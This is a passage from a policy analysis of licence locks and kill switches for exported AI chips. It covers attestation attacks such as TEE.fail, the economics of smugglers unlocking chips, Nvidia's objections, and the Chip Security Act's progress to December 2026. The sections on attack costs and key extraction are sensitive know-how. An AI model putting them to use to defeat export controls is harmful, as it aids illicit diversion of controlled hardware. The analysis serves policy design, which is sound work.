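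Data-centre chips also have stronger protection. The maintainer of one unlocking project said that the Hopper and Blackwell generations were out of scope for the project's approach, though this does not rule out other approaches. A firmware licence would still share the main weakness of the gaming cards, which is that one flaw could unlock every chip.

### Attacks on attestation

Chips use attestation keys to prove what they are and what they are running. In October 2025 a team led by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract these keys from current Intel and AMD processors and use them to undermine attestation for Nvidia GPUs. The team called the attack TEE.fail.

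The researchers obtained keys belonging to individual machines, but not the master keys that Intel and AMD each held to certify their own processors. Both companies had already said that they did not design the protection to stop physical attacks of this kind. An export-control lock would have to be designed to stop them.

The result matters more for attestation and location checks before a renewal than for the operating licence itself, since it does not show that anyone can forge a licence. Those checks would be worthless if a smuggler could extract the private key inside an Nvidia GPU as cheaply, but the researchers did not report extracting that key. The attack also suits a covertly adversarial setting, because a dishonest provider could carry it out in its own data centre and leave little for the issuer to see.

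Researchers choose their targets to learn something, and their employers pay for their time. A smuggler has to recover the money.

### When unlocking pays

Suppose an attacker spends a one-off amount, *F*, on finding a way round a lock, and then spends *c* on each chip. If the attack unlocks *n* chips and adds *V* to the value of each, the total cost is *F* + *n* × *c* and the total gain is *n* × *V*. Dividing both by *n* gives the condition for a profit:

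*F*/*n* + *c* < *V*

Take the secret $1 billion project that Petrie wants his silicon lock to withstand. Before counting *c*, it would cost:

$1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = $100,000 per chip

$1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = $10,000 per chip

*V* is the difference between what a chip is worth unlocked and what it is worth locked. The servers that reached Shanghai Kezhan labelled as storage chassis cost $264,108 each. If each held eight Hopper chips, that is about $33,000 per chip, including its share of the server. Chinese grey-market prices are one and a half to two times the manufacturer's, so an unlocked chip would sell for roughly $50,000 to $66,000. A locked one would be worth very little, apart from the memory and other parts of the server around it.

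If *V* is $50,000, unlocking 10,000 chips would lose money, while unlocking 100,000 would be profitable as long as *c* stayed below $40,000. The project would break even at 20,000 chips if *c* were zero, and at about 33,000 if *c* were $20,000. An attacker who thought the project had only a 50% chance of success would need at least 40,000 chips to expect to break even, even if *c* were zero.

Smugglers have probably moved enough hardware into China to reach those numbers, but many groups share the trade, and few could organise an attack on all the hardware.

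A firmware lock and a silicon lock fail this test in different ways. If one flaw in the firmware opens every chip, *c* is close to zero and the result depends almost entirely on *F*. If finding the flaw costs $5 million, an attacker with 10,000 chips spends $500 per chip, about 1% of *V*. A silicon lock with thousands of security blocks on each chip might force an attacker to repeat slow, delicate work on every chip, which would keep *c* high no matter how many chips he has.

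The cost per chip should also include chips that the attacker ruins. If one in five is destroyed, he loses a quarter of a chip for every one that he unlocks:

$33,000 × 0.25 = $8,250

Delay also costs the smugglers money. At a rent of $2 an hour, a chip in constant use earns about $17,500 a year before electricity costs. If a lock kept 100,000 smuggled chips idle for a year, their owners would lose about $1.75 billion in rent, which is more than the whole attack would cost. This loss is the best argument for a lock that is strong but not unbreakable. By the time somebody opens it, newer chips may have made the smuggled ones much less valuable.

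The test could understate the risk for three reasons. First, attackers can share what they find, as the hobbyists did with the gaming cards. Others can then use the method without paying *F*, so unlocking a chip is worthwhile for them if *c* is less than *V*. Second, a government might value a chip at far more than its market price. If it valued each chip at $150,000 for a military project, spending $1 billion to unlock 10,000 of them would be worthwhile. Third, the costs will change. O'Gara and colleagues note that the microscopes and ion-beam tools used to examine and alter chips are getting cheaper, although smaller circuits and more layers of wiring make the right spot harder to find.

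The test helps explain why nobody seems to have bothered to break Intel's On Demand, since customers could gain only a few extra features. For the gaming cards, *V* was modest but *n* was very large. A licensed AI chip would be a more attractive target than either, because *V* is tens of thousands of dollars and a single buyer can own thousands of chips.

### Nvidia's claim about support

Nvidia argues that smuggled chips already lose much of their value. When the Financial Times reported in July 2025 on a large trade in banned chips, the company replied that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition", technically and economically, because Nvidia services and supports only authorised products.

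Support does matter, because chips fail and a liquid-cooled rack of 72 Blackwell chips is much harder to run than a few cards in an ordinary server. A buyer without a warranty has to keep spare parts, hire its own engineers and accept longer breakdowns. Support matters more as Nvidia's systems become more complex.

However, buyers seem willing to accept the loss of support. On the Chinese grey market, they still pay well above the manufacturer's price for chips that Nvidia won't support. They might pay even more for chips with full support, so the premium doesn't show that support is worthless, only that scarcity raises the price by more than the lack of support lowers it.

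Other companies also sell some of the services that Nvidia withholds. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in China specialised in repairing Nvidia's AI chips, including banned models, and that one repaired up to 500 a month. These repairs suggest that the chips fail often, as Nvidia would expect, but also that their owners find them worth repairing.

Refusing to support smuggled chips burdens their owners gradually, through repairs and lost time. An expired licence would remove nearly all of a chip's computing value within days or weeks, and a repair shop could restore it only by breaking the lock.

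## The dispute over kill switches and the state of the law

A lock that makes a smuggled chip nearly worthless could do the same to a lawful buyer's chip if the issuer refused to renew the licence. Nvidia has publicly opposed built-in controls of this kind since August 2025. As of 4 December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring exporters to check that nobody had diverted their AI chips, but lawmakers had been careful to keep the bill from ordering a lock that stops the chips from working.

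### Nvidia's case

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published on the company's website on 5 August 2025, argues against hardware controls that can remotely disable a GPU without its user's knowledge and consent. It also rejects backdoors, which are hidden ways around a system's normal protections. Nvidia says its chips have neither and never will.

Nvidia's main argument against kill switches is about security, because an attacker may learn how to trigger a function that disables a chip. Nvidia lists MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the products that use its GPUs, so the harm could spread well beyond AI companies. It calls a kill switch a single point of failure and contrasts it with the usual practice of layering several safeguards so that one flaw can't bring down a whole system. It also cites Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that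 let programs read data they should not have had access to. Governments and companies worked together to remove those flaws, and Nvidia argues that nobody should now add a flaw on purpose.

The other argument is that customers might not buy American chips if they don't trust the seller to leave them running. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the owner shouldn't be driving. Some supporters of chip locks point to features that let people find or wipe a lost phone, but Nvidia replies that those are optional software under the user's control.

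Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government introduced in 1993. The chip scrambled phone calls, but the government kept a copy of each chip's key so investigators could listen in. Nvidia says that researchers found fundamental flaws in the system and that the government's access undermined users' confidence.

### A licence that lapses and a command that kills

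The best reply to Nvidia is that an operating licence can work without any off command. The manufacturer could publish the design, let outside experts examine it and tell buyers about it before they pay. The design would not need to be secret, because the lock's security depends on the signing key.

If a chip obeys a signed shutdown command, someone who steals the signing key can stop every connected chip within seconds. If the chip only checks licences, the thief can issue extra ones, which would help smugglers but would not stop anyone's work. To stop honest owners' chips, the thief would have to prevent the issuer from renewing licences, perhaps by flooding its servers with traffic, until the current licences ran out. With weekly licences that chips renew two days early, engineers would have at least two days to respond.

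Some of the designs described earlier would lose part of this advantage. A chip that uses nonces starts with no allowance, so an attacker could stop a data centre's chips at once by disabling the issuer's servers and cutting the data centre's power. Petrie's firmware would discard a chip's allowance if its measurements disagreed, and an intruder in the owner's network might be able to cause such a disagreement. A case that destroys the chip inside it when a sensor detects a break-in comes closest to what Nvidia fears. These features make smuggling harder, but a vandal could also try to trigger any of them.

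Publishing the design would not settle whether buyers can trust the chip either. Auditors can confirm that a lock works as described, but showing that the chip contains no hidden controls is much harder. Buyers already have to trust Nvidia on this, since secure boot accepts any firmware the company signs. With a licence lock, they would also have to trust the licence issuer.

The Clipper chip is a less exact precedent than Nvidia suggests. It threatened the privacy of its users' calls, whereas an operating licence need not reveal anything about a customer's data. Its best-known flaw let users make calls that investigators could not decrypt. Each encrypted call included a block of data that investigators needed to recover the key, and the receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to verify the block. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed,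 which took about 65,000 attempts on average. A licence with a modern digital signature would not have this weakness, because an attacker could not find a valid signature by guessing.

But the Clipper chip does support Nvidia's argument about trust. The US government split each chip's key between two of its own agencies so that neither could use it alone, and few people bought the devices. Splitting a licence signing key between two American offices would probably do as little to reassure a buyer in Malaysia.

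Nvidia is also right that phone theft locks are different, because an owner who turns one on can turn it off again. A chip lock meant only to prevent theft could give cloud providers the same choice. A lock meant to enforce export controls would have to be mandatory, whether or not it is called a kill switch, because the customer may be the one sending the chips to China.

### What China asked Nvidia

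Taipei Times (2025) reported that Nvidia published its statement in English and Chinese about a week after China's internet regulator had summoned the company. The regulator was concerned about American proposals to put tracking functions in exported chips. It asked about the H20, which Nvidia had weakened so that it could sell it in China under US export rules. According to a news report quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, the regulator said American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. Schneier gives no evidence for the claim, and Nvidia denied it.

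A proposal in Washington was enough to raise doubts about chips already on sale. An actual lock would raise more doubts, and a promise that it only withholds licence renewals might not ease them much.

China's reaction is weak evidence of how a cloud company in Malaysia or France would weigh a published lock against the chance to buy more Nvidia hardware. The controls are aimed at China, and its government has its own reasons to encourage suspicion of American chips, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese ones. Still, Chinese suppliers could repeat the accusation to cloud companies in other countries, and a licence lock would make it partly true.

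### The industry association's objection

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review.

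Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who helped to write the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had been more confident in technical discussions, where their reaction had been "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster's account is plausible because Nvidia now sells Fleet Intelligence, which can estimate which country a chip is in. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, concluded in September 2026 that checking location by signal was also the cheapest of the methods the Act allows.

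None of this answers the SIA's objection to licence keys, because a lock has to withstand an owner who wants to break it, while locating a chip requires it to answer a message. No prototype of such a lock has been published, so "new" and "untested" are accurate. "Infeasible" is harder to defend for a firmware version, given what Nvidia's H100 can already do. The sensible response would be a trial on a few thousand chips whose owners volunteer, before any government makes the lock compulsory.

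Supporters of tracking have also made a licence lock harder to defend. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, says they would not create a kill switch because a chip would keep working normally even after someone moved it. That is a fair defence of location checks, but by the same reasoning a licence lock would be a kill switch, because it would stop the chip from working for anyone but its authorised customer.

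### Would locked chips cost American companies sales?

Industry executives say that compulsory tracking would discourage export deals, and trade groups warn that American companies would lose ground to Chinese ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, offers a precedent from 1998, when Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as weapons after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. The author voted for the change. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the American rules, which he thinks hurt the industry Congress had meant to protect.

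He worries that AI chips will go the same way. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, shipped 572,000 within China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. These figures are weaker evidence than the satellite example because they cover sales inside China, where American rules already keep out Nvidia's best products. They do not show how buyers elsewhere would react to a lock.

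Much depends on what the buyer could get instead. A Malaysian provider that can choose between a locked Nvidia chip and an unlocked one will prefer the unlocked one. But if Washington would otherwise refuse the sale, the provider may prefer a locked chip to none, and the lock adds a sale for Nvidia. The satellite makers gained no such sales, because the 1998 law added restrictions without opening any new market.

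### The buyer's dependence on the issuer

Careful engineering can reduce the risk from hackers, and clear rules the risk of mistakes. But an operating licence is meant to let the issuer refuse renewal, so a foreign buyer would depend for years on a decision made abroad.

Buyers of Nvidia chips already depend on the United States for new chips, spare parts and support. But even a blacklisted company like Megaspeed can keep running the chips it has while it looks for another supplier. With a licence lock, it could lose the use of those chips too.

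For a commercial buyer this risk has a price. Suppose the Malaysian provider paid $33 million for its 1,000 chips, including its servers, and believes there is a 2% chance each year that the issuer will cut it off through no fault of its own. Over four years the chance is:

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.078, or about 8%

The expected loss of hardware is therefore at most $2.6 million, and less in practice because the chips lose value as they age. Losing customers would add to the company's total loss. A cloud company might well accept that risk to get chips it could not otherwise buy, especially at a lower price.

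A defence ministry or a central bank would find this calculation less comforting. Washington would be most likely to refuse renewals during a serious quarrel with the buyer's country, when replacement chips would also be hardest to get. An independent issuer and a right of appeal would help, but a government facing a crisis could override both. For these buyers, Nvidia's objection about trust seems to deserve more weight than its objection about hackers.

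### Foster's two aims

Foster was a particle physicist before he entered Congress, and he designed several computer chips. On 5 May 2025 he described a planned bill that would give the Commerce Department six months to write rules for tracking and controlling chips, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). The rules would provide for checking that chips were where their export licences allowed, and for stopping chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls.

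Foster said much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Reuters' sources also said Google tracks the location of AI chips across its own data centres for security. Tim Fist, who co-wrote *Secure, Governable Chips*, expected location checks to identify a chip's country but little more. He thought even this would help the Commerce Department, which had no way of deciding which exported chips to investigate.

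Stopping unlicensed chips from starting would be more complex, and Foster said discussions about it should begin. He said he had gathered enough advice to ask chip companies how they would do it. In his talk to AI safety researchers, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, he named "collaborative GPU licensing" as one of three proposals, alongside secure digital identities and circuits that can prove a chip's location.

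Only location checks made it into the bill. On 15 May 2025, eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to build location verification into AI chips before exporting them (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, was the lead sponsor, and Foster was the leading Democrat. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists a Senate companion bill from Republican Tom Cotton.

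### What the Chip Security Act says

Congress had not released the final text by 4 December 2026. The best guide to it is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the Act dated 28 June that he offered as an amendment. Later negotiations may have changed the details.

The amendment gives the Commerce Department a year after the Act becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered AI chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a forbidden destination. It need not be part of the chip. Timing a chip's replies to a server in a known place would count, but so would regular inspections or stocktakes at the customer's site, or statements from a trusted American company that it still has all its chips. Commerce could set different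 requirements for different regions and companies.

The text covers only chips and systems designed or marketed for data centres. This partly answers Nvidia's warning about MRI machines and cars, although hospitals that rent computing power from a data centre would still rely on covered chips.

Commerce would then study stronger mechanisms, beginning within two years and repeating the study annually for three more years. It would have to examine ways to prevent tampering and any other method it considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. It would also have to assess whether each method could slow the chips down or introduce new security flaws, and estimate what it would cost an attacker to defeat the method on a large scale. The study could include an operating licence, since these are the right questions to ask about one.

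It is less clear whether Commerce could later require a licence lock under the Act. The amendment lets it require stronger mechanisms that it considers appropriate, but also states that nothing in the Act directs it to require any mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing makes a device work only inside a certain area, and a licence that the issuer renews only for chips in Malaysia would have much the same effect.

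The words "directs it" mean that Commerce has no duty to require a lock, but they do not plainly forbid one. A company fighting a rule that required locks would argue that Congress named kill switches because it did not want them. The government would reply that Congress knows how to write a ban and chose not to. The amendment also leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers as they were, so the department might be able to rely on older export law even if the company won the argument about the Act.

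Congress has made the bill more flexible. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), an earlier discussion draft from that August, was stricter about later improvements.

| Subject | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | A mechanism that permits location verification | A mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted the chip |
| Stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require any that it identifies | Commerce may require those it considers appropriate |
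| Incentives | Must include faster export licensing for improved chips | Commerce decides what to offer |
| Kill switches and geofencing | The Act does not require them | The Act does not direct Commerce to require them |

If the June text became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce might take until the end of 2030 to require a lock, and might never require one. Its first report would be due in late July 2027 and its final rule on diversion checks by the end of that year. The first study of stronger mechanisms would be due by the end of 2028, and Commerce could then take up to two more years to impose one. If the lock had to be built into the silicon, Petrie and Aarne's timetable for replacing the chips already in use would start only after that, unless manufacturers had begun earlier on their own.

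Commerce could also waive the Act's requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other export powers could not deal with competing foreign chips. It would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

### Where the bill stood on 4 December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 to approve the Chip Security Act, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced chips needs to know that they won't end up with the Chinese military. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that carrying out the committee's version would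 cost the government about $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, eight days after the Senate had failed to begin debate on its own (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). In mid-October the Senate's version was still the text of its Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). That version contained the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), which noted that the Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers without endorsing them.

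On 4 December Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last necessary approval the day before. Her anonymous sources said the measure had changed very little. She wrote that it would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, which is consistent with the June amendment.

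The Act was therefore very likely to become law, but both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. However, a new Congress takes over on 3 January 2027, and if the bill had not become law by then, supporters would have to reintroduce the Act.

### The operating licences Foster wants next

Foster told MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, the part of his plan that the Act left out. A chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect, according to Newsroom America.

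He had not published a text by 4 December, and the accounts of the interview omit most of the details that would determine how well the lock worked. They do not say whether "connect" means joining a network or starting to compute. An isolated server in Shenzhen would keep working if its chips needed a licence only to join a network, but not if they needed one to start. The accounts also do not say how long a licence would last or who would issue it. If a chip needed to verify its licence only once, thieves could use any chip they stole after that.

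Foster's chances look better than they did in 2025. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and he told the magazine that the scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed had increased support among his colleagues. But the Chip Security Act attracted members of both parties partly because it did not require a kill switch. They may not be willing to go further and back an operating licence, and President Trump could still veto it.

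### What existing law could require

The Commerce Department might not need Foster's bill to require locks on newly exported chips. American law already gives it broad authority to allow or block exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. The department can attach conditions to the export licences it grants. If it can refuse a sale, it can probably approve one on condition that the chips carry a working licence check.

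The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers exports, re-exports to another country and transfers to a new user within the same foreign country. It also exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual procedures for suing a federal agency, which makes them hard to challenge. This gives the government room to experiment with a lock, but it leaves foreign buyers with little protection from an arbitrary refusal. No court appears to have ruled on a condition that makes an exported chip stop working.

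A lock imposed through export law would also leave a gap, because the law does not govern chips that stay in the United States, and the June amendment excludes them too. If Nvidia sold unlocked chips to American customers and locked ones to foreigners, smugglers would try to buy the American ones and ship them out. Nvidia could put the same lock on every chip and have American chips start with a permanent licence, but smugglers would then try to buy those. Closing the gap would take either a new law covering domestic chips or a check that stopped chips with permanent licences from working abroad.

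Commerce has much less power over chips already sold. A Malaysian provider that keeps its chips in place needs no new export licence, so the department has no licence to attach a condition to. It could attach one if the provider sold 400 of the chips to a company in Thailand, because that would be a re-export. The June amendment would also apply to such a resale, although inspections could satisfy it for an old chip without new firmware.

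The November 2026 rule on remote access gives Commerce another way to seek firmware locks. If a data centre abroad needs permission to rent a large number of chips to a company headquartered in China, Commerce could ask for a lock in return. The legal basis for this is less certain. The Remote Access Security Act, a separate proposal in Congress, would give Commerce explicit authority to regulate such rentals, and CBS News reports that Nvidia supports putting that authority into law.

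Even a clear legal order would affect only the chips whose owners installed the new firmware. An owner's home government could forbid the update, and an owner who had paid for a chip without a lock could fairly object to having one added later. For chips already sold, incentives therefore look more promising than orders.

### Conditional permission to export

Congress has shown some interest in loosening export rules for chips that have security mechanisms. The June amendment would require Commerce to include any recommendations for doing so in its reports.

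Suppose the Malaysian provider applies to import another 1,000 chips and Commerce is inclined to refuse. Commerce could offer to approve 250 if they carry weekly operating licences and the provider adds the licensing firmware to its older chips. After a year of renewals and inspections without problems, Commerce could approve the rest. The provider would get chips it could not otherwise buy, and Commerce would gain some control over chips that had left the country without a lock.

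Choosing the customers is difficult. Commerce would have the most to offer companies it would otherwise turn down because it doesn't trust them. But a dishonest customer could keep renewing the licences of diverted chips. Approving doubtful buyers because their chips had a lock could therefore increase smuggling, unless renewals also depended on location checks and surprise inspections.

A customer that Commerce trusts is a better candidate for the lock, since the main danger with such a customer is theft by outsiders. It might accept the lock in return for quicker approvals or larger orders. Insurers could also charge less to cover chips that thieves cannot use. These rewards are smaller than permission to buy chips at all, so they would attract customers only if the lock seldom interrupted their work.

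Any bargain of this kind also requires the buyer to trust the US government to keep its side. US export rules for AI chips have already changed sharply from one administration to the next. A buyer who accepted a lock in exchange for easier export terms could lose those terms after the next election and still have the lock.
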